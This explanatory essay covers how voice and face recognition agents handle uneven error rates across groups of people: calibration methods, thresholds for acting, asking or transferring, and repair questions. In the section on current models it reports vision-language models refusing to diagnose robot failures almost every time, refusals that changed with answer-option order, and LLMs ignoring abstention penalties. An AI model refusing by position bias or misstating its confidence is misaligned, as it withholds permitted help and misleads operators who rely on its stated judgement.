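For faces, a fixed threshold could reject one group's photographs more often than another's. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) check for this in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* by comparing scores across six regions of birth. They use only immigration photographs that staff took under controlled conditions, so a difference between regions would point to the scoring algorithm rather than the camera or the person's behaviour. Software that measures underexposure could mistake dark skin for bad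 lighting, and OFIQ's developers are reworking their underexposure measure for the next version. Age may also affect scores. The *OFIQ FAQ* from eu-LISA, the EU agency that helps maintain the tool, addresses whether smooth young skin counts as less sharp. It explains that the sharpness measure combines several filters, but this doesn't settle whether age still affects the score.

One way to avoid shutting out people whose fingerprints scan poorly is to relax the quality threshold. Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances* describes how UNHCR's fingerprint system collects images for 30 seconds. It requires high quality at first and gradually accepts less, down to a fixed minimum. Someone with worn fingertips can then register with the best print the scanner captured.

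NIST's quality tests concern missed matches, but excellent photographs of two different people can also be falsely matched. *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly*, by Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues, questions the usual view that quality is a property of a single image, because matching always involves a pair. An agent checking the identity of a woman from a group with many false matches should therefore not rely on a good quality score to rule one out.

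### Corrections, repeats and hang-ups

The person often notices an error before the agent detects it. Misheard callers say "no", repeat themselves, speak more slowly, ask for a human or hang up. Unlike a confidence score, these reactions do not depend on how well the speech recogniser estimates its own accuracy.

But people can correct only the errors they notice. Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 German speakers to correct transcripts while listening to the audio. They removed about 47% of the errors in a single pass without replay. Underlining low-confidence words made almost no difference. They removed 48% of the errors when the software underlined about 4% of words, and 45% when it underlined many more. At the 4% setting, people were more likely to change errors that were underlined, but they did not fix more errors overall.

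A telephone caller is usually worse placed than these volunteers, because they can't check the transcript unless the agent reads it back. Any correction goes through the same recogniser, which may get that wrong too. Someone with aphasia or dementia may find it hard to object, and a tired caller may say "yes" to a wrong postcode just to finish. Callers may hang up because they got what they needed or because they despaired, and the Doncaster patient who hung up in tears was counted as an answered call.

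Reactions are even less help with false matches, because an impostor whom a door camera wrongly accepts has no reason to complain.

An agent can check what it recognised against records. If a postcode doesn't exist or a name and date of birth match no patient, something is probably wrong, even if the recogniser's confidence score was high. The check fails when the error produces another valid entry, such as a neighbouring postcode or a different patient with a similar name.

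### When 0.9 means 55%

Suppose an agent reports a confidence of 0.9 for each of 1,000 transcripts. Group A accounts for 900 of them, of which 90% are correct, and group B accounts for the other 100, of which 55% are correct. Overall, 865 are correct, so the agent looks almost calibrated. Lowering every 0.9 to 0.865 would make its confidence match its overall accuracy, but it would then be slightly too cautious with group A and still far too confident with group B.

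Group recalibration corrects the agent's confidence scores by measuring accuracy at each score within each group. The agent keeps a score of 0.9 for group A and lowers it to 0.55 for group B. Its transcripts for group B are no more accurate, and it still can't tell which 45 of the 100 are wrong, but it no longer treats the transcripts as reliable.

The new figure can still hide differences. If group B's transcripts are right 75% of the time on landlines and 35% on mobiles, and the callers are evenly split, 0.55 is correct for the group and wrong for both kinds of call. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multicalibration*, deals with many overlapping groups at once. Let *Y* be 1 if a transcript is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *f(x)* be the confidence for input *x*. For every group *g* on a chosen list and every confidence level *v*, the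 method requires

|*E*[*Y* | *f(x)* = *v*, *x* in *g*] − *v*| ≤ *α*,

where *α* is a small tolerance such as 0.05. In words, whenever the agent states a confidence of *v* for members of a listed group, its accuracy must be within *α* of *v*.

To achieve this, the developer searches for a group and a confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ by more than *α*, changes the confidence there to match the accuracy, and searches again. Each correction reduces the average squared error of the confidence scores. For instance, moving group B from 0.9 to 0.55 lowers the error on those transcripts by 0.35², or about 0.12. The error can't fall below zero, so the search eventually stops. The list of groups can include some defined by the call itself, such as "quiet voice on a mobile".

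Conformal prediction gives the agent a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. A developer takes *n* examples with known answers and scores each as 1 minus the probability the recogniser assigned to the correct answer. For a 90% target, the developer sorts these scores from low to high and uses the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off *q*. For a new caller, the agent keeps every possible answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than *q*. The set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the recogniser's probabilities are badly calibrated.

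With a single cut-off for everyone, that 90% could consist of 94% for group A and 54% for group B. Group-wise conformal prediction calculates a separate cut-off, *q*, for each group, so both reach 90%. The sets for group B will usually be larger. An agent might have one likely postcode for a caller from group A and four for a caller from group B, which at least shows that it needs more information from the second caller. The method suits closed lists such as postcodes or appointment times better than free speech, where the right sentence may not be among the candidates.

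| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Group recalibration | Checked transcripts from each group at each confidence level, and the caller's group | Confidence close to average accuracy in each group, within sampling error |
| Multicalibration | Checked transcripts from every listed group, and a rule that decides who belongs to each | Confidence within *α* of accuracy in all listed groups that are large enough to measure |
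| Group-wise conformal prediction | Examples with known answers from each group, and the caller's group | Sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time in each group, on average |

Collecting enough data is manageable for large groups but difficult for small ones. With 100 checked transcripts at one confidence level, a measured accuracy of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 400 the margin is about 5. Conformal prediction needs at least nine examples per group for a 90% target, but several hundred for a stable cut-off. All three guarantees concern averages, so they don't establish how accurate the agent is for one particular person. They hold only while new calls resemble the test data, and a software update can invalidate them.

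### Guessing a caller's group

Two of these methods require knowing the caller's group, and so does multicalibration if its list of groups includes accents or disabilities. Few callers volunteer this information, so an agent would often have to guess it.

The argument for guessing a caller's group from their accent is that it makes the agent's estimates more accurate. If the agent knows that a caller belongs to group B, its best estimate of the chance that it is right is 55%, and acting as though it were 90% will lead to mistakes that harm that caller. The score of 0.9 is also a generalisation about other people, mostly from group A, so ignoring the accent doesn't make the agent neutral.

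Guessing a caller's group is less useful than knowing it, though. Suppose software that detects accents is right 80% of the time for both groups. Of the 1,000 callers above, it assigns 260 to group B, but 180 of them belong to group A. The agent's best estimate for these 260 callers is therefore 79%, not 55%. If it asks an extra question whenever its estimate is below 80%, it will question all 260, even though more than two thirds of them don't have the accent the software detected.

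Guessing also raises a privacy problem. A patient who rings to book an appointment has not agreed to let software infer her race or diagnose dementia from her voice, and a stored guess could reach people who use it for something else. Busch quotes ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard on measuring differences between groups in biometric systems: "Demographic group membership should not be inferred directly from biometric samples." The rule is about testing, but an agent that makes such guesses during calls intrudes further because it acts on them.

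The agent also risks stereotyping the caller. It can lower its confidence in a transcript without thinking less of the speaker, but a caller who always has to spell everything may not feel the difference. If the agent passes the label "group B" to other software, the label could affect decisions that have nothing to do with hearing.

Another objection is that statistics about a group may be poor evidence about an individual. In an example from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, but few people would want a court to fine someone on that basis. A common explanation is that the statistic would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. Similarly, a caller would have the same accent even if the agent had heard every word correctly. A postcode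 that matches no address is better evidence of a mishearing, because it would be unlikely if the agent had heard correctly.

This objection is strong when an agent uses group evidence to refuse or accuse someone, but weaker when it uses that evidence to doubt a transcript. A court has to justify a penalty, while an agent that asks one more question causes a small inconvenience and may prevent a more serious problem.

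In most cases the agent doesn't need to know which group a speaker belongs to. Transcription errors come directly from the sound of the speech, not the speaker's race, and the agent already has the sound. In the Alexa recordings, a quiet voice and unsteady loudness predicted errors, so an agent could respond to those without guessing who has dementia. The add-on built by Huo and colleagues similarly predicts overconfidence from a summary of the whole utterance's sound. Such a summary may still act as a proxy for accent, so operators need to check its effects by group. They can do that with volunteers who state their own accent or disability.

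The agent can also learn from the caller's corrections. The next table continues the example of groups A and B, assuming that callers correct every error and that errors are independent within each group.

| What the agent has learned | Best estimate of accuracy at a stated 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 86.5% |
| Software guesses accent B | 79% |
| The caller has corrected one transcript | 78% |
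| The caller has corrected two in a row | 66% |
| One correction, then three transcripts confirmed as right | 86% |

The agent learns about as much from one correction as from the accent software, and far more from a second. Three confirmed transcripts almost offset one error. The agent therefore soon treats someone with a strong accent normally if it understands them well, and it helps someone from group A if it keeps mishearing them.

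The drawback of relying on corrections is that the caller has to experience an error first, and the agent learns nothing from errors nobody notices. Remembering corrections between calls would spare people from starting again each time, but it would create another sensitive record, because many of the callers the software cannot understand will have disabilities. Saved corrections may also be wrong for the next call, since several people may share a phone and a voice can change after a stroke or an operation. An agent can avoid most of these problems by forgetting the corrections when the call ends, unless the caller asks it to remember them.

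## When should it act, ask or hand over?

A 55% chance that an agent heard a caller correctly may be good enough for reading out a clinic's opening hours, but it is far too low for cancelling an operation. Whether the agent should act, ask or hand over depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much trouble a question would cause, and whether the agent would understand the answer. Designers can easily overlook the last of these.

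### Chow's reject rule

The standard starting point is a rule from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for abstaining. If *p* is the probability that the system's best answer is right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − *p*. The system should answer when this is less than *c*, which means when *p* is above 1 − *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.2, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure.

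The rule doesn't require a precise *p*. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system that knows *p* is above 0.8 can answer without knowing whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps with small groups of callers, for whom the system's accuracy is hard to measure exactly. If the estimate for a group is 55%, give or take 10 points, the whole range is below 80%, so checking more transcripts would not change the decision.

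However, the rule fails if *p* is consistently too high or too low. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that giving each possible answer its own threshold can work better. When they classified farmland in remote-sensing images, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate they plotted (up to 20%). But they tuned the thresholds on the test data, which probably exaggerates the gain.

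Those thresholds are set for answers rather than people, but the same reasoning applies to callers. In the earlier example, the agent stated a confidence of 0.9 for both groups, although it was far less accurate for group B. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore let it act for both groups, and one of 0.95 would stop it for both. The agent needs either a corrected *p* or a separate threshold for each group.

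### The price of a mistake

In its basic form, Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, adapt it to voice agents whose actions carry different risks and that can ask a question instead of acting. Let *G* be the gain from a correct action, *C* the cost of a wrong one and κ the cost of asking, which is mainly the user's effort. On average, acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*. If a question always settles the matter, asking is worth *G* − κ. Acting is at least as good as asking when

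*p* ≥ 1 − κ/(*G* + *C*).

A mistake leaves the user *G* + *C* worse off than a success, because the user misses the gain *G* and suffers the harm *C*. The agent should ask when the expected loss from acting, (1 − *p*)(*G* + *C*), is greater than the loss from asking.

Latif and colleagues set *G* at 1 and κ at 0.3. For a harmless lookup, such as reading out opening hours, *C* might be 1, which gives a threshold of 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85. A payment is hard to reverse, so *C* might be 10, and the threshold rises to 1 − 0.3/11, or about 0.97. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore look up the opening hours without asking but confirm the payment. One that is 55% sure should ask in both cases.

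Some experimental evidence supports weighing the stakes this way. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the expected benefit of each question with the effort it would require from the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds for each task.

Hearing the words correctly isn't enough to justify an action. Latif and colleagues define *p* as the probability that the person was speaking to the agent, had the authority to request the action, and said what the agent thinks they said. If each of these is 95% likely and they are independent, *p* is only 86%, barely enough for the lookup. Person-dependent error can lower several of these probabilities at once. If an unusual voice reduces the agent's confidence in the speaker's identity to 80% and in the words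 to 70%, *p* falls to 53%.

The formula above also assumes that questions always work. Latif and colleagues give another version, in which a question settles the matter with probability *q*. If it fails, the agent does nothing, which costs the user *M* because a genuine request goes unanswered. The threshold becomes

1 − [(1 − *q*)(*G* + *M*) + κ]/(*G* + *C*).

The next table sets *M* at 0.5, as in their experiments. Its last row is for a hypothetical caller whose answers the agent usually mishears.

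| Chance that a question settles the matter | Threshold for a lookup | Threshold for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The less likely a question is to work, the less sure the agent has to be before it acts. For a lookup, it must be 85% sure with a caller it understands easily, but only 40% sure with one it usually mishears. These thresholds are right for an agent that can only guess or ask a question that will probably fail, but they set the lowest standard for the people it already serves worst. A better design gives the agent more options, such as a keypad, a text link or a receptionist, and has it weigh those against acting too.

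### Asking a caller the agent cannot understand

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) models a choice between acting and asking when answers can be useless or wrong. A simulated robot arm has failed at a task, such as picking up an object. It can carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis, or first ask a person what went wrong. The model assigns a penalty of 1 to the right repair and 3 to a question. A wrong repair has a penalty 10 higher than the right one because the robot has to undo it and start again. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. After a useless answer, the robot uses its own diagnosis.

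If that diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the average costs are:

- Acting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 11 = 11 − 10*p*
- Asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*

Acting and asking have the same loss when *p* is about 0.588, so the robot should ask below that point and act above it. At *p* = 0.4, the loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At *p* = 0.8, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

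Suppose a telephone agent faces the same costs with a caller whose speech it recognises poorly. The numbers for this caller are illustrative. The caller knows the right answer, but the same recogniser has to transcribe it, so the agent gets the right answer 40% of the time, a useless one 40% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. At *p* = 0.4, asking now costs 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 7.0 + 0.2 × 11 = 8.4. Handing over to a receptionist who costs 4 and is right 95% of the time brings the total to 5.5.

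| Choice at *p* = 0.4 | Price | Right / useless / wrong | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the first guess | 0 | – | 7.0 |
| Ask a caller the agent understands well | 3 | 80% / 15% / 5% | 5.4 |
| Ask a caller the agent often mishears | 3 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 8.4 |
| Hand over to a receptionist | 4 | 95% / 0% / 5% | 5.5 |

Asking again is therefore the wrong remedy when the agent misperceives the answer in the same way as the original request. In this example, asking again is even worse than guessing.

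Many phone systems ask first and transfer the caller only if that fails. Suppose the agent does this, transferring the caller whenever an answer is useless. For the caller it understands well, the average penalty is 5.2, slightly lower than for an immediate transfer. For the caller it often mishears, the average penalty is 7.8, so the agent should transfer that person at once.

Switching to another channel can work as well as transferring the call. If the second caller can type the answer, and typing restores the 80%, 15% and 5% split, the cost of asking is 5.4 again. A spoken question may also be worthwhile if the recogniser can reliably identify the answer, as it might with a plain "yes" or "no". The receptionist's 95% is optimistic if the receptionist also struggles to understand the caller.

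The robot study offers some evidence that the value of asking a question depends on how well the robot's model understands the answer. In the main tests, a scripted helper named the cause of the failure in words close to those in the robot's list of options. Pathak and Krishna then reworded the answers, for example by saying that the object kept sliding out of the robot's fingers. On the cases where the model had asked, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. Two other models lost much less accuracy.

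The robot could also check another of its own sensors. A specialised classifier using force readings from the wrist and gripper identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best image classifier. Pathak and Krishna assigned a penalty of 0.5 to checking the force readings. When asking a question carried a penalty of 6 or more, checking them had the lowest penalty for four of the six models they tested, although none of the models read the force data nearly as well as the specialised classifier.

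### What current models do

None of those six models followed the rule. They were open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters that take both images and text. Some seemed cautious because they answered "cannot be determined" to nearly every question about why the robot had failed. But when Pathak and Krishna moved that option from the end of the list to the start, refusal rates fell from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type they checked. With the refusal option first, Qwen2.5-VL chose whichever option was second in 33 of 35 failed grasps. A designer who tested only the original order could easily have mistaken the refusals for good judgement. The two Cosmos models were a partial exception, since they kept refusing to diagnose failed grasps wherever the option appeared.

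The models also did not adjust when Pathak and Krishna raised the penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10. Given how rarely the models diagnosed failed grasps correctly, most should have asked at penalties of 1 and 3 and acted at 6 and 10. Three of them always asked, whatever the penalty, and Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. The models' stated confidence did not help either, and Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 on every failed grasp. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend setting the threshold for asking from accuracy measured before deployment.

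These were small models, and each type of failure had only 35 or 36 test cases, but larger models have shown a similar weakness on written questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models from several companies that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. The models answered almost everything, even when the penalty made abstaining far better. When the researchers themselves applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence, every model scored better on the hardest test. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that 11 leading models almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

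More recent models respond to some instructions. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on questions half of which called for a refusal. Without extra instructions, the four models examined more closely answered over 70% of the questions. A short hint about refusing made all four more careful, but an instruction to consider the risk of each question had inconsistent effects.

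Putting the rule in a separate component is therefore safer than relying on the model to follow it. Latif and colleagues built one, a decision layer between the model that proposes an action and the software that carries it out. The layer checks who is speaking, whether they are addressing the agent, how clear the words are and how risky the action is. It then has the agent act, wait, ask or stay silent.

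Smart glasses pick up a lot of side talk, meaning speech not directed at the agent. In tests on recordings from smart glasses, the audio model Qwen2-Audio acted on 41% of side talk without the layer and between 7% and 10% with it, depending on the version. The best prompt tested only reduced the figure to 19%.

Most of the improvement came from judging whether the speech was meant for the agent. A threshold on transcript confidence alone left the figure at 37%, so this result doesn't show that a decision layer fixes mishearing. But when the researchers removed the action's risk from the layer's inputs, the agent carried out five times as many risky requests with the wrong content, mostly because of misheard names and numbers.

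When the simulated recogniser was overconfident, layers that ignored risk let through wrong high-risk actions about 7% of the time, whereas well-tuned layers that accounted for risk stayed at or below 0.3%. In the main simulation, the best policy was to confirm every high-risk action, which an operator could do without knowing *p* precisely. But the simulation had only two levels of risk, which favours such a simple policy.

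The layer's questions made the service slightly worse for people with genuine requests. The model served 88% of these requests without the layer and 85% with it, assuming every question succeeded, or 79% if only 80% of questions did. By the same arithmetic, it would serve about 68% of genuine requests from users for whom only 40% of questions succeed.

### Who sets the costs

Anyone who chooses a confidence threshold also decides how heavily to weigh mistakes. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a scoring system in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the threshold. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. An engineer who picks 0.75 because it seems reasonable has decided that a mistake is three times as bad as a success is good, perhaps without consulting anyone whom the mistake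 would harm.

It is hard to find a neutral source for how much weight each kind of mistake should get. Lei and colleagues had AI models judge how serious an error would be on each of 15,000 questions. On a sample of 1,500, the models' ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. That is fairly good agreement about questions in general, but it doesn't establish how much a missed appointment would harm a particular patient. The ranking of the models themselves also depended on the penalty for an unnecessary refusal. It was fairly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially from 16 upwards. An operator who sets a very high penalty for transfers may therefore choose a different system from one who sets a low penalty.

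Organisations that run automated systems often have a financial reason to avoid transfers to a person. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) notes that organisations adopt automated call routing to reduce the cost of call centres. It proposes a cost-benefit rule for transferring callers to a human operator, which combines the chance that a call will fail with a model of the queue. *Complementary Computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007) returned to the problem and showed that the decision to transfer depends on both the system's competence and how busy the receptionists are.

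It makes sense for an agent to consider the queue before transferring a caller, since a transfer is worth less if the caller then waits for an hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust when its customer-service agents escalate a case if staff are scarce.

But when the receptionist is busy, callers the agent often mishears are worse affected. In the earlier illustration, suppose the penalty for a transfer rises from 4 to 8. The agent can still ask the caller it understands well, for a total penalty of 5.4. For the caller it often mishears, the best remaining option is to act on a guess that is wrong 60% of the time, for a penalty of 7.0. An operator who raises the threshold for transfers at busy times should therefore keep another option available for such callers.

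### Whose costs count

The effort of answering a question also varies between people. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for such differences by letting the penalty for abstaining vary from case to case. Spelling a surname may take most callers a few seconds but exhaust someone with a severe stammer. If κ rises from 0.3 to 0.8 for that person, the threshold for a lookup falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The agent then asks fewer questions but makes more mistakes. Some people would prefer that, but the operator shouldn't assume so. An easier way to answer could spare the caller both the effort and the mistakes.

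Averages can hide a large loss to a small group. Suppose again that group A has 900 callers, heard correctly 90% of the time, and group B has 100, heard correctly 55% of the time. For a lookup with the values above, acting is worth 0.8 per caller in group A and 0.1 in group B. Asking is worth 0.7 per caller in both groups if the question works. Acting for everyone is worth 730 in total and asking everyone is worth 700, so an operator who wants one policy will choose to act. Acting for group A and asking group B raises the total to 790, which makes this policy better overall as well as better for group B.

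That policy still places the burden of questions on the same people every time they call. The formula scores each decision separately, so one question for each of 50 callers counts the same as 50 questions for one caller. When Latif and colleagues tuned a decision layer only to maximise average value, it never acted and asked questions 78% of the time. They concluded that designers should treat reducing the burden on users as a separate goal.

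A system's mistakes can harm people who never use it. A shop that uses face recognition to look for known thieves loses money when it misses one, but a false match harms an innocent customer. Suppose that catching a thief is worth 1 and a careful check by staff costs 0.3. If the shop counts only its own losses and sets *C* at 0, it can act without a check under the formula when it is 70% sure. If it sets *C* at 100 to reflect the harm of a wrongful arrest, it has to be 99.7% sure.

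## How should it ask, and what should it say about its own limits?

Suppose a caller says "Cancel my appointment on the thirtieth", and the agent can't tell whether the date was the 13th or the 30th. A wrong cancellation would do enough harm to justify asking. The question the agent chooses affects how much work the caller has to do and whether the speech recogniser will transcribe the answer correctly.

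### Six ways to repair a misunderstanding

| Repair | What the agent might say | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | "Could you say that again?" | A passing noise covered most of the sentence | The recogniser makes the same mistake, or mishears a word it had right |
| Repeat one span | "Which date did you say?" | The agent understood the rest | The error is in a part the agent trusts |
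| Confirm a guess | "Did you say the thirtieth?" | One reading is far more probable than the others | A tired caller says yes to a wrong guess |
| Choose between options | "Say one for the thirteenth or two for the thirtieth" | A few readings cover nearly all the probability | The right answer is not on the list |
| Spell | "Could you spell the surname?" | The word is a name or a technical term | Many letters sound alike, and some people find spelling aloud hard |
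| Switch channel | "Please type the date on your keypad" | The recogniser fails on this voice | The caller can't use the other route |

Suppose the agent gives the 13th a probability of 48%, the 30th 42% and all other dates combined 10%. If it asks whether the caller said the thirteenth, it will get a "yes" 48% of the time. If it offers both dates, one of them will be right 90% of the time. However, if the caller answers with the date, the recogniser has to distinguish the same two similar words again. Numbering the options avoids this, because "one" and "two" sound quite different.

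Spelling has a similar weakness, as the τ-Voice tests showed, perhaps because a single letter gives the recogniser almost no context.

For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) asked 16 multilingual or multicultural users who had had bad experiences with voice assistants to write the messages they would like to hear after an error. Several wanted the assistant to ask only for the missing detail, or to offer options, so they wouldn't have to repeat the whole request. These are the preferences of a small group, and Wenzel and Kaufman did not test whether the messages work better.

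### Asking only for what a repetition would fix

To ask about one span, an agent has to know where the error is, and it should also know whether a repetition would help. In October, *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) introduced PARDON, which tries to predict both while the person is still speaking.

1. The researchers start with recordings of meetings and dinner parties in which a distant microphone and one worn by the speaker picked up the same speech. They run the same recogniser on both versions.
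2. They align the two transcripts. Where the distant version differs from the close one, a cleaner repetition would probably have changed the result. Some differences fit several alignments equally well, so each token gets a probability of error instead of a yes or no.
3. A small neural network learns to predict these probabilities from the distant recording alone, using the recogniser's internal signals. It also estimates how many words are missing.
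4. In use, the network scores each word as the speaker talks, and the system groups high-scoring neighbours into a span of up to six words.
5. The agent quotes the words on either side of the span and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them.
6. The recogniser transcribes the reply, and a language model uses it to rewrite that span and nothing else.

The score in step 4 is the expected number of errors that a repetition would fix. If *e* is the probability of a fixable error at a token, *d* the probability that such an error consists of missing words, and *ℓ* the number of missing words, the score is

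*m* = *e* [(1 − *d*) + *dℓ*].

For example, if *e* is 0.6, *d* is 0.5 and *ℓ* is 3, the score is 1.2. The system compares the scores with a penalty for asking. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an interruption plus 0.3 for each repeated word. The system would ask about three neighbouring words with scores of 0.8, 1.2 and 0.7, because the question would fix 2.7 errors on average and the penalty would be 1.9. It would not ask about a single word with a score of 0.8, because the penalty would be 1.3.

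PARDON reduced word error rates by up to 24% in relative terms. In one set of meetings, it lowered the recogniser's error rate from about 30% to about 23% when a synthetic voice gave the replies, and to about 25% when the replies came from the speaker's own close microphone. These are relative reductions of 23% and 16%. A language model that chose among the recogniser's alternative transcripts achieved a relative reduction of 6% without asking anything.

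These gains required about five interruptions per minute of speech, which few callers would tolerate. No real person answered the questions, so the test doesn't show how people would respond. Some questions also introduced errors. In one published example, PARDON asked about a word the recogniser had got right, and the correction deleted it.

### Errors that remain in clean audio

PARDON's training target leaves out any error that also appears in the transcript of the close recording. If a recogniser transcribes a speaker's "pen" as "pin" with both microphones, the two transcripts agree, and the network learns that there is nothing for a repetition to fix. Person-dependent errors often occur with both microphones, because a better microphone doesn't change an accent or make slurred speech clearer.

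The network correctly predicts that repeating "pen" would not help, but the agent then asks nothing and acts on "pin". A low score can mean either that the agent heard the word correctly or that it misheard the word in a way repetition can't fix, and the agent can't tell which. It therefore needs a separate test for errors that repetition can't fix, and a question other than "Could you repeat that?"

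The opposite mistake is also possible. For recordings with no close microphone, Parashar and colleagues show that a synthetic voice reading the correct transcript can replace the clean version. But the synthetic voice doesn't have the speaker's accent, so an error caused by the accent may disappear. The network would then learn that repetition fixes such errors, even though a real speaker would repeat the words in the same accent.

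Parashar and colleagues warn that PARDON may interrupt people with under-represented accents more often, but they did not measure this. An operator would need to count both the interruptions and the errors PARDON misses, because few interruptions could mean either good recognition or missed errors.

### Matching the question to the cause

*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to diagnose why the recogniser failed before choosing a question. Its detectors look for words spoiled by bad sound, words that are clear but unfamiliar to the recogniser (such as rare names, jargon and accented pronunciations), and words missing from the transcript.

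A language model, GPT-5.2, then writes the question. If the sound is bad, it asks the speaker to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If a word is unfamiliar, it asks for the spelling or an explanation. If a word seems to have both problems, the system treats it as unfamiliar, because repeating it would not help.

Peng and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of questions and compared the results with a language model that corrected the transcript without asking.

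| Speech | Word error rate at first | After correction without questions | After up to three rounds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News read aloud | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Indian English | 6.1% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 17.1% | 12.1% |

The questions helped when speech was accented or noisy, because the recogniser's list of alternatives often lacked the right words and only the speaker could supply them. They added nothing when the speech was clear and read aloud.

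The answers came from a simulated user with a clear synthetic voice, which made the task easier than with a real caller. When Peng and colleagues cloned the original Indian English speakers' voices for the answers, the final error rate was 5.2% instead of 4.7%, so about a third of the improvement disappeared. The clones had lost part of the accent, so real speakers would probably benefit even less.

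In another test, the system received the simulated user's answers as text. This increased the relative reduction in errors on the noisy financial calls from about 30% to over 45%. That is good evidence for switching to typed answers, which don't go through the recogniser that caused the problem.

In one successful dialogue, the recogniser transcribed a sentence of about 40 words with an error rate of 41%, turning "our reserves" into "auto reserves" and "gradation" into "radiation". The system needed three questions to bring the error rate down to 2.4%. It first asked the simulated speaker to repeat most of the sentence and confirm "auto reserves", then to repeat the opening, and finally to confirm one more phrase.

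In one failed dialogue, the simulated speaker said "We were dunzo", slang for finished. The speaker spelled the word out letter by letter, but the system still ended up with "Zoe". Asking the right question is therefore not enough if a language model can override the answer. A designer could have ordinary software join the letters and read them back to the caller, so that a more familiar word can't replace them.

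The larger weakness is detecting errors. In a test on accented English, the detectors flagged only 39% of the wrong words, so the system didn't ask about the rest. A confidence measure found a third as many with the same number of false alarms. In the Indian English test, the system never flagged the errors in 266 utterances, and their transcripts hardly changed.

### What repeated failure does to people

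An extra question takes most callers a few seconds to answer, but for people who are asked one on every call, it can also come to feel like a judgement on how they speak.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks, in videos and survey answers. When errors occurred, 77% felt frustrated, about half felt angry and about a third felt anxious. Nearly all (93%) had changed the way they spoke so the technology would understand them. Most blamed the technology for the errors, but 17% blamed their own speech.

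These percentages do not apply to African Americans in general, because the study selected people who had experienced errors and believed the way they spoke caused them. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether other users would have felt the same about equally frequent errors.

Wenzel and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* They randomly assigned 54 Black and 54 white Americans to a voice assistant that failed on about 36% of requests or one that failed on about 7%. A researcher secretly controlled the assistant, so people in the same condition got the same errors however they spoke.

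Black participants who encountered many errors were more self-conscious than those who encountered few. They also had lower self-esteem and less positive mood, and they rated the assistant lower. White participants showed little difference on most measures, though their self-esteem also fell by a smaller amount.

Because the errors were identical, differences in recognition can't explain the different reactions. Wenzel and colleagues think the errors reminded Black participants of other times people had misunderstood or stereotyped them. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the reactions, not whether such memories caused them. It also covered a single short session with an assistant whose voice sounded white, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects.

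An agent that keeps saying "I didn't understand" may hurt the caller even if it never acts on a wrong guess. In three of the five scripted errors in the high-error condition, the assistant only told the user that it had not understood. In the other two, it did the wrong thing, such as playing Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's. The experiment did not separate the two types, so it can't show which did more harm.

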